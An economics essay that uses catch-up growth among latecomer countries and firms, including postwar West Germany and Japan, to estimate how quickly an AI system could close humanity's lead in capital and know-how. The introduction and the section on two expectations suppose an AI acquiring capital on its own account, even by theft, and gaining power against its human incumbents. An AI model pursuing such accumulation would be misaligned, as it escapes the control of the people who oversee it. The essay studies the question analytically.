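# How fast advanced AI could close humanity's lead in capital and know-how: evidence from latecomer economies and firms

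## The question and the arithmetic of catching up

Catch-up growth occurs when a poorer country grows faster than richer ones and narrows the gap, usually by adopting machines and methods that the richer ones already have. Firms also catch up when they enter an industry as newcomers and in time match the companies that built it. In both cases, the latecomer is the party that starts with less capital and know-how, and the incumbent is the party that holds the lead.

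Advanced artificial intelligence may turn out to be an unusual latecomer. Suppose AI systems learn to do all the work that people do, at least as well as people do it. They would still begin with almost nothing of their own. People own the factories, ports and power stations and run the banks and courts, and much of what keeps these going is in the heads and habits of the staff. How long would such a capable latecomer need to catch up? The latecomer could be an AI system acting on its own account or an automated branch of industry with human owners. The arithmetic is the same for both, though the consequences for people are very different.

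The situation is similar when a gifted baker moves to a town where one family owns every bakery. The newcomer bakes better bread, but the family has forty ovens to the newcomer's one, the shop on the main square, a standing order from the school, and employees who know which oven runs hot. Skill affects how fast the new business grows, but the newcomer still has to acquire thirty-nine more ovens to match the family's.

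### What the lead consists of

Produced capital is the part of humanity's lead that statisticians can count. It consists of machines, buildings, power plants, roads and other physical assets that people have made. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* valued the world's stock at $359 trillion in 2018, across 146 countries. That was up from $196 trillion in 1995, in the same 2018 dollars, or growth of about 2.6% a year. According to the 2024 edition of the same accounts, *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth*, North America, Europe and East Asia had 94% of the world's produced capital in 2020, which means that much of humanity is itself a latecomer.

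The official total is rough, and in places broader than the everyday meaning of the term. It includes intellectual property, urban land, which nobody produced, and houses, which an AI would have little reason to match. Because better data are lacking, the 2024 edition values urban land at 24% of the other produced assets in every country and year, though the World Bank concedes that there is growing evidence against this. Removing the same mark-up from the 2018 figure would leave about $290 trillion.

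The capital lead does not include human capital, the largest item in the accounts. The World Bank defines human capital as the present value of the labour force's lifetime earnings, which came to $732 trillion in 2018, about twice the value of produced capital. An AI that can do people's work supplies its own labour, and the computer chips and robots it needs for this count as produced capital.

Know-how is the knowledge that makes capital productive, whether it is written down or carried by people and organisations. The official figure of $359 trillion includes patents and some other intellectual property but leaves out most know-how. Commenting on the World Bank's numbers, the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022) wrote that this sort of capital, including the ways that firms and public institutions support an economy, probably matters about as much as produced capital and is much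 harder to estimate. No measurement supports that judgement, but it gives a sense of how much the official figure might be missing.

The rest of the lead consists of complementary assets, which are the finance, suppliers, distribution, customers and legal rights that a latecomer needs to profit from a new ability. A baker who learns to make better bread earns nothing from it without flour on credit, a counter to sell it over and a certificate from the health inspector. A latecomer with money can buy some of these assets, but others, such as the legal right to own property or sign contracts, depend on what the incumbent is willing to grant.

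### The closing time

The capital lead, R, is the incumbent's stock of productive assets divided by the latecomer's. For the forty ovens against one, R is 40. The closing time, T, is the number of years until the two stocks are equal.

Suppose that each stock grows at a steady rate, gN for the latecomer and gI for the incumbent. These are continuous rates, which means that growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. After t years the latecomer's stock has multiplied by e^(gN × t) and the incumbent's by e^(gI × t), where e is the constant 2.718. The latecomer draws level when its extra growth has made up the whole of the starting ratio:

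R = e^((gN − gI) × T)

Take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides, divide by the difference in growth rates, and the closing time is

T = ln(R) / (gN − gI)

Suppose a latecomer has a hundredth of the incumbent's capital and grows at 10% a year, while the incumbent grows at 3%, a little faster than the world's produced capital has grown since 1995. Then T is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by 0.07, or about 66 years. (With annual instead of continuous compounding, it is 70.) The incumbent's growth accounts for about 20 of those years, since the latecomer would need only 46 if the incumbent didn't grow. By the time the latecomer catches up, the incumbent has about seven times its original capital, and the latecomer has about 720 times its own.

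If the latecomer's capital instead doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is ln(2), or about 69%. The gap in growth rates is then 66 percentage points, and the closing time falls to about 7 years. The incumbent's growth hardly matters at this speed, because its stock grows by less than a quarter before the latecomer catches up.

A latecomer that doubles every year closes a lead of a million to one in about 21 years, because a million is only about twenty doublings. Measured against the World Bank's total for 2018, a latecomer that far behind would start with $359 million, roughly the price of one sizeable factory.

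Closing times in years, for an incumbent growing at 3%:

| Latecomer's growth | Lead of 10 | Lead of 100 | Lead of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 115 | 230 | 691 |
| 10% a year | 33 | 66 | 197 |
| Doubling every two years | 7.3 | 14.5 | 43.6 |
| Doubling every year | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20.8 |

If the latecomer and the incumbent grow equally fast, the ratio between them stays the same and the lead never closes, however able the latecomer is and however rich both become. If the incumbent grows faster, the lead widens. Something like this has happened to the world's poorest countries. World Bank figures show that total wealth per head in the high-income countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, was 50 times that of low-income countries in 1995 and 54 times in 2018. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it groups countries by their 2018 income, so the poor group excludes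 any that had already climbed out of it. If the trend continued, the countries still in that group would never catch up.

The formula uses the logarithm of the lead, so a lead of a million takes only three times as long to close as a lead of a hundred, though it is ten thousand times as large. The roughness of the official total therefore matters less than one might expect. If unrecorded know-how is worth as much as all produced capital, the true lead is twice the measured one, which adds about one year for a latecomer that doubles yearly and ten years for one that grows at 10%. Excluding urban land shortens the closing time by four months in the fast case and three years in the slow one. A mistake about growth rates matters far more, because halving the gap between gN and gI doubles the closing time.

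That calculation treats know-how as capital that grows at the same rate as machinery, which is optimistic about how quickly a latecomer can catch up. A latecomer can copy some know-how in an afternoon, but the rest may take decades to acquire, and extra machinery can't replace it in the meantime.

A latecomer can also narrow the lead by gaining the use of capital that already exists, which lowers R at once. If the latecomer with $359 million borrows, rents or buys its way into control of 1% of the world's produced capital, about $3.6 trillion, R drops from a million to roughly 100. The remaining closing time falls from 21 years to 7 for a latecomer that doubles yearly, and from 197 years to 66 for one that grows at 10%, so access saves the slow grower many more years. This simple calculation leaves out the drawbacks of access. Paying rent leaves less to reinvest, which lowers gN, and an owner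 who lets a building can end the lease.

If a latecomer has no capital, R has no finite value and the latecomer has nothing to grow from. It needs enough access to the incumbent's stock to get its first capital, whether through wages, a loan, a gift or theft.

Steady growth is the least realistic assumption here. If rates vary from year to year, the latecomer catches up once the yearly gaps in growth add up to ln(R), in any order. Five early years in which the latecomer grows only as fast as the incumbent delay catching up by exactly five years, and a latecomer that slows down as it gets closer will take longer than you would expect from its early pace. Which stock to compare also depends on the contest. A chipmaker trying to overtake a rival only has to match that rival's plants, not all the plants in the world.

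Compounding also makes a fast latecomer easy to overlook. In the example where a latecomer closes a million-to-one gap in 21 years, the incumbent would still hold about 1,300 times as much after ten years. South Asia is a milder case. According to the World Bank, its produced capital per head rose by nearly 500% between 1995 and 2020, or about 7% a year, but in 2020 the region had 1% of the world total.

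### Borrowing and what limits it

Borrowing here means acquiring technology, designs or methods that someone else developed, whether by purchase, licence, hiring or copying. The baker borrows by buying a recipe book or hiring away one of the family's staff. Borrowing speeds up growth because the latecomer pays for the result and skips the years of failed attempts that led to it.

Leapfrogging means starting with a new generation of technology without first building the old one. A baker who starts with electric ovens never pays for a brick oven or its chimney, while the family, with forty brick ovens in good order, has some reason to delay switching. Leapfrogging shrinks the incumbent's effective lead because newcomers no longer need to match everything it owns. The family still benefits from the shop on the square and the school's standing order, which are as useful with electric ovens as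 with brick ones.

How much a latecomer gains from borrowing depends on its absorptive capacity, the prior skill it needs to understand and use what it borrows. A recipe that says to knead dough "until elastic" is nearly useless to someone who has never made bread. So the latecomers with the most to gain from borrowing can be the least able to do it, and money spent on machines may yield little until someone has learned to run them.

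Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing or by being shown, and that nobody has written down. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready but may not be able to explain how. Objects can carry tacit knowledge too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) gives the example of a factory, whose owner can use the intellectual work of the people who built it without an explicit record of that work. An AI could read everything on the internet without coming across this knowledge. Grace thinks AI systems could probably acquire it as people do, by copying habits, learning from others and using what others have made, if people gave them the same opportunities.

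### Two expectations about AI

Expectations about AI as a latecomer differ widely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, could operate robots as well as computers. The economy could then manufacture its own workers and double its physical output roughly every year, although production as a whole would take several years to double the first time. Grace expects AI systems to gain power less easily, because human power rests on a shared stock of knowledge and goods, and a newcomer's portion of it depends on the pay, rights and positions that others allow. In the formula, Binder's claim concerns gN, while Grace's argument mainly concerns R and who decides whether it falls. Both could be right, because machines might double every year while people continue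 to own them. The incumbent's capital would then double too, and the gap in growth rates would stay near zero.

Every country and firm that has caught up did so with human workers, who can't be manufactured on demand, so their growth rates are weak evidence about how fast a fully automated industry could grow. They are better evidence on the other questions, including how far borrowed machines take a latecomer when nobody trains the operators, how quickly capital comes back where know-how has survived a war, and how long a lead can last against a well-funded rival. Even on these questions, how well the evidence applies to AI depends much on what the latecomer was missing. A shortage of engineers can slow a country for decades but might not slow an AI at all, while a refused loan or a missing licence could stop either of them.

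## How fast countries have caught up on average

*The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin 2016) reports that South Korea's income per head rose from 9% of the American level in 1950 to 63% in 2008, while Bolivia's fell from 20% to 9%. Histories of catching up focus on countries like South Korea, so the average across latecomers is a useful starting point.

Most studies compare income per head or output per hour worked, which are easier to estimate for past periods than capital stocks. Both measures depend on know-how as well as machinery, so they are only a rough measure of the lead in capital.

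### The advantage of backwardness

In the 1950s and 1960s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a late start has advantages. A country that industrialises late can borrow from a large backlog of technology, and it has few owners of old machines to resist the new ones. He therefore expected more backward countries to start more abruptly, in a "great spurt", and their manufacturing to grow faster afterwards. He also expected them to favour big plants and producers' goods, such as machinery and steel, and to depend on an institution that could raise large amounts of capital, as Germany depended on its banks and Russia on the state.

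Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first statistical test. He took six European countries, whose spurts began between 1829 (France) and 1896 (Italy), and ranked them by how backward each was at the time. He used three measures: income per head relative to England's, the share of workers in farming relative to England's, and simply how late the spurt came. He then checked whether the more backward countries also ranked higher on manufacturing growth and on producers' goods, and lower on the growth of farm productivity. The first two predictions held and the third failed, according to the summary by Gardiner (2022), in *How far can Gerschenkron's theory of Economic Backwardness be applied...?*

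With only six countries, one or two odd cases could have changed the result. Barsby also found that the countries with later spurts already made a larger share of producers' goods when their spurts began. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. He concluded that latecomers had been absorbing technology gradually for some time before growth took off, so counting the years from the start of a spurt underestimates how long catching up took.

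The evidence on finance is mixed too. In *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, Good (1973) compared bank assets with national output in eight countries. Banks grew fastest in Germany and Belgium, as Gerschenkron's account implies, but they started from almost nothing. Twenty years into Germany's industrial spurt, its bank assets equaled 16% of output, compared with 30% in England at the same stage. Good suggested that the banks may have been catching up with industry's demands instead of leading it.

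Gerschenkron doubted that his pattern would hold outside Europe, and a second article by Barsby, in 1973, found that it did not. Gardiner looked for the pattern in China, India, Brazil, Australia and South Africa and found no sign of it either. Gardiner's study was a school prize essay with rough data, but bad data can't easily explain one of its comparisons. China in 1980 and India in 1982 both had less than a fiftieth of American income per head. Over the next ten years, manufacturing output more than quadrupled in China but rose by only 39% in India, where the government had cut tariffs but still made it very hard for firms to close or lay off workers.

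### Social capability

*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains why starting behind might help a country grow faster. When the leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine, it gains twenty years of technical progress. A latecomer's twenty-year-old machine may have been obsolete when it was new, so replacing it with the best available model brings a bigger gain. The gains get smaller as the latecomer's equipment approaches the leader's, and catching up slows down.

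Catch-up is conditional because countries are rarely backward by accident. Whatever kept a country from using good technology in the past will probably still be there when it tries to borrow technology from others. Abramovitz said such countries lack "social capability", a term he took from the economists Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. It covers technical competence, experience of running large organisations, financial markets that can fund them, and openness to new firms. It is similar to absorptive capacity, but describes a whole society. Abramovitz described the countries with the most potential to catch up as "technologically backward but socially advanced".

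Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew how to measure social capability. This is a serious weakness, because anyone can then explain a country's failure afterwards by saying it lacked social capability. The comparison of China and India fits the idea but can't test it.

His own evidence covered output per hour in 16 countries that were industrialised by 1979. The lower a country's productivity was in 1870, the faster its productivity grew over the next 109 years, with a rank correlation of −0.97. The correlation varied between periods, from −0.32 for 1870–1890 to −0.92 for 1950–1979. It was positive from 1938 to 1950 because the war hit the poorer countries harder.

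This record is less encouraging than it looks, for two reasons. First, Abramovitz pointed out that he had picked countries already known to have succeeded. When the economist Bradford De Long later chose 22 countries by their income in 1870 instead, the convergence disappeared, as Barro (2012) recounts in *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*. Second, the latecomers mostly caught up with one another, and on average they made no net gain on the United States in more than a century.

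Abramovitz thought the technology of the period suited America, which had the large market and plentiful raw materials it required. A country with neither could borrow the designs but would not get the same benefit. Two world wars also widened the gap. The latecomers had a large backlog of technology to borrow, the skills to use it, open trade and heavy investment all at once only after 1945. West Germany and Japan did especially well in those years.

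### The standard growth model

The usual way to put a number on catch-up is the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Each country invests a fixed share of its output. Some of its capital wears out every year, and the rest has to equip a growing workforce. Extra machines add less and less to output as a country acquires more of them, so capital per worker settles at a long-run level, which depends on how much the country saves. Near that level, the share of the remaining gap that closes each year is

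λ = (1 − a)(n + g + d)

Here n is the growth rate of the workforce, g is the growth in output per worker that comes from technical progress, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The symbol a is capital's weight in production, meaning that a country with 1% more capital produces a% more.

Suppose that n + g + d is 8%, a is 1/3, and a country has 90 units of capital per worker when its long-run level is 100. Each year it needs to invest 8% of the 90 units, or 7.2, to offset wear and keep up with growth in the workforce and technology. It would invest 8 units a year if it had all 100. With 90, its output is only about 3.4% below the long-run level, so it invests about 7.7. The extra investment of roughly half a unit closes about 5% of the ten-unit gap each year.

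At that rate, half the gap closes in 13 years. If a is 2/3, λ falls to 2.7% and the half-life doubles to 26 years. A larger a slows catch-up because a shortage of capital then reduces a country's output more, leaving it less to invest.

The right value of a depends on what counts as capital. Machines and buildings earn about a third of national income. But skills also take years of investment to build, and Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *The Empirics of Economic Growth*, treated them as a second kind of capital. In the United States, the minimum wage, roughly the pay of someone with no training, had averaged 30% to 50% of the manufacturing wage. They took the rest of the manufacturing wage as the return on skill, which puts skill's share of national income between a third and a half. With a third for each kind of capital and n + g + d at 6%, the gap closes at 2% a year and halves in about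 35 years, compared with 17 years if only machines and buildings count as capital.

Counting skills as capital also makes the size of the gaps more believable. If technology is the same everywhere, a country needs a thousand times as much capital per worker to be ten times as rich as another when a is 1/3, but only about 32 times as much when a is 2/3.

As a approaches 1, λ approaches zero. Extra capital then stays equally useful however much a country already has, so a poor country gains no more from a new machine than a rich one does. This matters for an economy in which machines do all the work, because nearly every input would be capital that the economy can produce. Such an economy might grow very fast, but a latecomer would get no automatic help from being behind. To catch up, it would have to reinvest a larger share of its output than the incumbent, or use that investment better.

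The latecomer's growth advantage in the model equals λ times the logarithm of the income ratio, so it shrinks as the gap closes, whereas the closing-time formula assumes steady growth. If income differs tenfold and λ is 2%, the latecomer at first grows 4.6 percentage points faster than the incumbent. The ratio falls to about 3.2 after 35 years and 1.8 after 70. In the model, the two incomes never become equal, and the latecomer needs about 160 years to get within a tenth of the incumbent's income.

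### What the estimates show

Barro's "iron law of convergence" says that about 2% of a gap closes each year. At that rate, closing half of the gap takes 35 years and closing 90% takes 115. The figure came partly from Barro and Sala-i-Martin's work on 48 American states in *Convergence*. It implies that the South would need about a century to come close to the rest of the country, even though they shared a currency, federal laws and a language.

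For whole countries the law is weaker, because it holds only between countries with similar saving, schooling, population growth and institutions. Economists call this conditional convergence. A poor country can follow the law exactly and stay poor, because it is converging on its own low long-run level. The difference shows up clearly in the results of Mankiw, Romer and Weil for 1960 to 1985:

| Countries | Convergence a year, comparing starting income alone | Allowing for investment and workforce growth | Allowing for schooling as well |
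|---|---|---|---|
| 98, excluding oil producers | −0.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 75 of these | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 22 OECD members | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The first column of numbers is the relevant one for estimating how long a latecomer will take to catch up. Across the 98 countries, poor countries did not grow faster than rich ones. The later columns describe what would happen if poor countries invested and educated people as rich ones do, but investment and education are a large part of what poor countries would need to change.

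Estimates of the conditional rate also depend on method. Barro found 1.7% a year for 80 countries since the 1960s and 2.4% for 28 countries since 1870. He raised the second estimate to 2.6% in *Convergence and Modernization* (2014). The long-run estimates give each country its own constant to account for unmeasured lasting advantages. Barro argues that doing this with only a few decades of data makes convergence look much too fast. His estimates imply a half-life of 27 to 41 years.

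Differences in skills, saving and institutions partly explain why catch-up is slower than the simple model predicts. Differences in know-how are another reason. Solow's model is often applied as if technology improved at the same rate everywhere, but McQuinn and Whelan, in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross Country Growth Dynamics*, found that this assumption did not fit the data. Battisti, di Vaio and Zeira (2014), in *Convergence and Divergence in Growth Regressions*, separated the build-up of capital from the growth of productivity. They found that a country's output moves towards the level its own productivity can support at close to 2% a year, which is a normal rate, but that in many countries productivity itself was falling further behind the best in the world.

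### Factories and the countries around them

Manufacturing has a better record of catching up than whole economies do. Barro reports that the economist Dani Rodrik found convergence in labour productivity across manufacturing industries in 118 countries, even without adjusting for differences in schooling or institutions. This may be because a factory that exports has to meet foreign buyers' standards and can buy the same machines as its rivals.

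In *Industrial Catching Up in the Poor Periphery 1870-1975*, Williamson (2011) compared industrial growth in poorer countries with that of the United States, Germany and Britain. Between 1920 and 1939 the latecomers grew 1.55 percentage points a year faster, partly because the Depression had slowed the incumbents. Between 1950 and 1975 the latecomers grew nearly 8% a year, 3.29 points faster than the incumbents. Even at this pace, a latecomer with a tenth of the incumbent's output would need 70 years to catch up, compared with almost 150 at the earlier pace.

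In *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson (2012) found that countries with less manufacturing output per head tended to increase it faster between 1920 and 1990. This tendency was strongest from 1950 to 1973 and faded away after 1990.

This is compatible with Rodrik's finding because the two measures differ. Manufacturing output per head depends on how productive factory workers are and on what share of people work in factories. If a country's factories modernise but employ only one worker in twenty, the other nineteen gain little directly.

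Modern industry also reached countries at very different times. Bénétrix and colleagues recorded when each country first averaged 5% industrial growth over ten years. By the First World War, countries with 42% of Asia's 2007 population had done so. By 1973, nearly two centuries after industrialisation began in England, the share was 94% in Asia but only 33% in sub-Saharan Africa. Estimates of convergence among countries already growing leave out this wait.

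### Since the 1990s

Poor countries as a group did better from the mid-1990s. Verspagen and Kaltenberg (2015), in *Catching-Up in a Globalised Context*, ranked countries by income and tracked growth at fixed points in the ranking. From 1950 to 2008, income grew by 3.0% a year at the 80th percentile, 2.1% at the 40th and 1.0% at the 20th, so the gaps widened. Between 2000 and 2008, the middle was gaining, with growth of 3.6% at the 40th percentile and 3.0% at the 80th, but the 20th percentile grew by only 0.8%.

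With an advantage of only 0.6 points, a country with a fifth of the incumbent's income would need about 270 years to catch up. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* found a faster rate, which rose over time to 1.5% a year in the most recent decade it studied. That rate would halve a gap in just under 50 years. But this was again conditional convergence, so the estimate allowed for differences in education and other national characteristics. Johnson and Papageorgiou (2018), in *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?*, concluded that developing countries as a group had made no progress in closing the income gap over half a century.

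Catch-up looks stronger when one counts people instead of countries. Barro found that income differences among 34 countries had narrowed since the late 1970s, especially when he weighted each country by population, because China and India had joined the world market. Growth in these two countries can change the prospects of a third of humanity but barely affects an average that counts each country once.

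### How long fast growth lasts

History gives little support to the common forecast that a latecomer's growth spurt will continue for decades. Bénétrix and colleagues compared each country's industrial growth in one period with its growth in the next. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the nineteenth century but 0.3 or less in the twentieth. If the spread of growth rates stays the same, a correlation of 0.3 means that a country growing five points faster than average in one period would be expected to grow only one and a half points faster than average in the next.

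Slower growth can add decades to the time a country needs to catch up, as it did for Thailand. Lin reports that Thailand's income per head grew by 7.2% a year in the decade before the 1997 Asian financial crisis and by 3.4% a year from 1999 to 2010. In 2008 it was 28% of the American level. If rich countries grow at about 2% a year, Thailand would close the rest of the gap in about 25 years at the earlier pace, but would need more than 90 at the later one. Malaysia's growth slowed by almost as much.

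Economists call this the middle-income trap, though "trap" may suggest too definite a mechanism, since the slowdown is partly a return to ordinary growth. Some countries fell further behind the United States. Argentina's income per person fell from 52% of the American level in 1950 to 35% in 2008, and Venezuela's fell from 78% to 34% despite its oil.

Verspagen and Kaltenberg found that countries very rarely rose far in the world income ranking. They divided countries into five equal groups by income. About half of the 132 countries stayed in the same group between 1950 and 1989, and only four moved up three groups between 1950 and 2008. One was Oman, which struck oil, and the others were South Korea, Taiwan and China. South Korea and Taiwan took about 50 years to reach the top group.

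### The fastest growth on record

Equatorial Guinea made the fastest gain in Lin's figures, rising from 8% of American income per head in 1980 to 71% in 2008, but this came from oil. Among economies that grew by making things, South Korea gained most over the full 58 years. Its income rose sevenfold relative to America's, growing about 3.4 percentage points a year faster on average. The Soviet Union was still well behind the West when it ended, although its growth had impressed observers for a time.

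China caught up faster, but over a shorter period. Its income per head rose from 6% of the American level in 1980 to 22% in 2008, so it grew about 4.6 percentage points a year faster than America's. By the closing-time formula, that pace would close a tenfold lead in 50 years, a hundredfold lead in about 100 and a millionfold lead in about 300. China would have to keep it up for 61 years to get from its 1980 level to American income, more than twice the 28 years between 1980 and 2008.

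## West Germany and Japan after 1945: rebuilding capital when the know-how survives

A country that has lost machines but kept the people who can run them should recover faster than a country that never had either. West Germany and Japan after the Second World War are the best-known examples, and the closest historical match to an AI that knows how to produce things but lacks the capital to do so. Both countries, however, kept far more capital than such an AI would start with.

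During the 1950s and 1960s, output per head grew by over 5% a year in Germany and over 8% in Japan, compared with 2% in the United States, according to Gilchrist and Williams (2004) in *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*. At 8% a year, output per head doubles every nine years.

### Losses and recovery

Gilchrist and Williams estimate that war damage and the dismantling of plants reduced each country's capital stock by about 20% to 25%. About 10 million people moved into West Germany between 1945 and 1953, and about 8 million returned to Japan from abroad, so the surviving capital had to serve more people. Even after several years of rebuilding, each country probably had about 20% too little capital in the early 1950s.

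West Germany's factories survived the war better than its housing. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) report in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* that industrial capacity in mid-1944 was more than a third larger than in 1936, because investment in war industries had added more capacity than bombing destroyed. By 1948 capacity was 17% below this peak but 13% above the 1936 level. The country's total capital stock was slightly smaller in 1950 than before the war, mainly because bombing had destroyed so much urban housing.

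Between 1944 and 1946, West German output fell by about 60%, but the capital stock fell by only about 17%. From mid-1944 Allied bombers had concentrated on power supplies, synthetic fuel plants and railways, and many factories that were still standing could no longer get coal. Some repairs were quick. Only 10% of German railways were working when Hitler died, but 93% were by June 1946, according to *World War II and COVID-19*, an article by the German broadcaster DW.

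Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures imply that West German output doubled from 1946 to 1950 while the capital stock grew by only 5%. Most of the output growth came from restarting idle plant, so it is poor evidence of how fast a latecomer could build new plant.

Gilchrist and Williams give dates and ratios for the recovery. "Efficiency" here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

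| Measure | West Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output regained its prewar peak | 1950 | 1954 |
| Labour productivity regained its prewar share of the US level | about 1960 | about 1960 |
| Manufacturing efficiency early in the catch-up, as a share of the US level | about 50% (1950) | about 33% (1955) |
| Manufacturing efficiency in 1980, as a share of the US level | 80% | 60% |

According to the last two rows, the countries closed 3% to 4% of the remaining gap in manufacturing efficiency each year, faster than Barro's 2%, though his figure is for whole economies.

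West Germany overtook Britain in output per hour during the 1960s. Its level was 76% of Britain's in 1938, 62% in 1950 and 96% by 1960. Eichengreen and Ritschl projected the 1900–1913 trend in German output per head forward. Output per head stayed below that trend between the wars, approached it during the war boom and then collapsed. It returned to the trend by about the early 1960s, and growth slowed.

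### The reconstruction thesis

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy proposed the reconstruction thesis to explain this pattern. He argued that an economy's potential output depends in the long run on the size and skills of its workforce, but that in the short run its output is limited by the existing machines and buildings and the technology built into them.

War can destroy workplaces while most of the skills survive. Each new machine then adds a lot to output, because somebody who can run it is waiting for a job. High returns attract investment and the economy grows fast. As workplaces catch up with the available skills, each new machine adds less. Growth slows to the rate at which the workforce gains new skills, and extra investment can't keep it higher for long.

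If Jánossy was right, an AI with great ability and little capital should also grow fast at first. If its abilities kept improving, this fast growth could last longer than it did in Germany, where skills improved slowly.

But West Germany may not have been short of machines. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that the destruction of urban housing left city factories short of workers. Many refugees had to live in the countryside, where there was little industry to employ them. In late 1948, about 44% of industrial machinery stood idle. At the end of 1950, unemployment was over 20% in rural Schleswig-Holstein and under 5% in industrial North Rhine-Westphalia. West Germany had the machines and the people, but in different places, and it needed to build homes to bring them together. An AI wouldn't need housing near the factory, so this delay may not apply to it.

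This changes the thesis but doesn't refute it, because growth still comes from removing a mismatch. Tests across many countries also support a large role for reconstruction. *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* (Dumke, 1990) found that reconstruction and the backlog of foreign technology both contributed substantially to growth in 16 rich countries between 1950 and 1980. *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (Vonyó, 2008) followed countries over time and attributed most of the growth of the core industrial nations in the 1950s and 1960s to reconstruction. It found that rapid catch-up in poorer OECD countries from the late 1950s came largely from modernising the structure of their economies.

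Petros Milionis and Vonyó (2015) put the effect of reconstruction even higher. They estimated that without it, world growth from 1950 to 1975 would have been 40% lower, and only slightly faster than in the following 25 years (abstract in Jayakumar, 2016, *Rethinking the Post-WW II Golden Age of Economic Growth*). They measured reconstruction by how far the war had pushed output down, so the estimate covers recovery from any kind of disruption, including broken supply chains and lost markets.

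### The machine gap

Lost capital alone does not explain why Germany and Japan kept growing fast long after output had regained its prewar level. In the standard growth model, a country that loses a fifth of its capital sees investment jump at once and then decline, but in Germany and Japan investment started low and rose. The model also implies implausible returns on capital. According to Gilchrist and Williams, one earlier attempt to fit it to the two countries produced a return of 500%.

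One explanation is a "machine gap". Much German and Japanese equipment dated from before or during the war and was far less efficient than American equipment. Both countries had been cut off from foreign technology during the military build-up and the war, and neither had made wide use of mass production before then. They could therefore borrow many better methods, but most required new plant.

In the model, as in Abramovitz's argument about replacing old equipment, each machine keeps the technology of the year it was built. Learning how a 1950 lathe works does not make a 1938 lathe any faster. A country therefore gains from better technology only as quickly as it replaces or adds machines, even when its engineers already understand the technology.

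The second assumption is that capital is "putty-clay". A firm can choose how much capital to spend per worker before it builds a machine, but not afterwards, and each machine in the model needs exactly one worker. If a bomb destroys a machine, its worker can't usefully share another one. Losing 20% of the capital stock therefore cuts employment by 15% and output by 17%. In the standard model, where all the workers can share the remaining machines, output falls by only 7%.

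Recovery then has two phases. While many people are out of work, the economy builds many fairly cheap machines (capital widening). Because these machines use modern technology, output grows faster than the capital stock. Once most people have jobs, firms spend more on each machine (capital deepening). Capital per worker now grows quickly, but efficiency grows more slowly because much of the old equipment is already gone.

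The two countries did go through these phases in this order:

| Average growth a year | Germany, 1950–60 | Germany, 1960–79 | Japan, 1950–60 | Japan, 1960–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4.8% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Capital per worker | 4.5% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 10.4% |

To reproduce this history, Gilchrist and Williams started the model with 20% too little capital and let new technology become available gradually, about three quarters of it within five years. In the model, capital then fell relative to output before rising again, as it did in both countries. Simulated employment started 16% below trend, compared with about 20% in reality. The simulated return on capital averaged 12% in the early 1950s and 22% in the late 1950s. Actual returns on shares were between 23% and 28%, so the simulated returns were too low but far closer than 500%.

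The model fits less well elsewhere. Employment recovered faster in the model than in either country, and Japan's investment share kept rising in the 1960s while the model's did not. Gilchrist and Williams chose the size of the technological improvement to match how far Germany had caught up by 1980, so the model can help explain the path of the catch-up but not its size.

Another possible explanation is that the two countries had an "idea gap", and that better methods spread gradually without needing new machines. Gilchrist and Williams simulated a version in which technology improved every machine at once. Efficiency jumped immediately and then hardly grew, unlike in the real economies. But they did not simulate ideas spreading slowly, which might have fitted better, so their result rules out only the simplest version of this explanation.

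If the machine gap is the right explanation, a latecomer's know-how speeds up growth by making each new machine more productive, but somebody still has to build the machines. West German capital grew by 5.7% a year in the 1950s, more slowly than output, which grew by 8%. At that rate, a latecomer would need roughly 180 years to catch up with an incumbent that had 100 times as much capital and whose capital grew by 3% a year. From 1960 to 1979, Japan's capital per worker grew about 8.5 percentage points a year faster than America's. If that difference lasted, it would close a hundredfold gap in 50 to 60 years.

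### Recovery or ordinary catching up

In explaining West Germany's growth in the 1950s, Eichengreen and Ritschl gave more weight to the collapse at the end of the war than to a long-standing gap in capital or technology. They first checked whether rebuilding capital could explain the growth by itself. If it could, capital per worker should have grown three times as fast as output per worker, because the standard growth model gives capital a weight of one third in production. Capital per worker instead grew more slowly, at 4.6% a year compared with 6.9% for output per worker, and it explains only about 1.5 percentage points of that 6.9%.

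Workers were also leaving small, unproductive farms for industry. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculated that this move added at most 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, even on the most generous assumption that farms lost no output. They attributed most of the remaining growth to recovery from the collapse of 1944–46. West German efficiency in 1950 was still 30% to 40% below its 1941 level.

In a comparison of 15 Western European countries, those whose output had fallen further tended to grow faster in the 1950s, which supports the view that West Germany's fast growth was partly a recovery from its collapse. When Eichengreen and Ritschl measured the fall in output from 1938 to 1948, West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the comparison predicted. When they measured it from 1941 to 1946, which captured the collapse better, the gap shrank to 0.6 points and could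 have been due to chance. Countries with more farm workers also grew faster, so the collapse wasn't the only cause.

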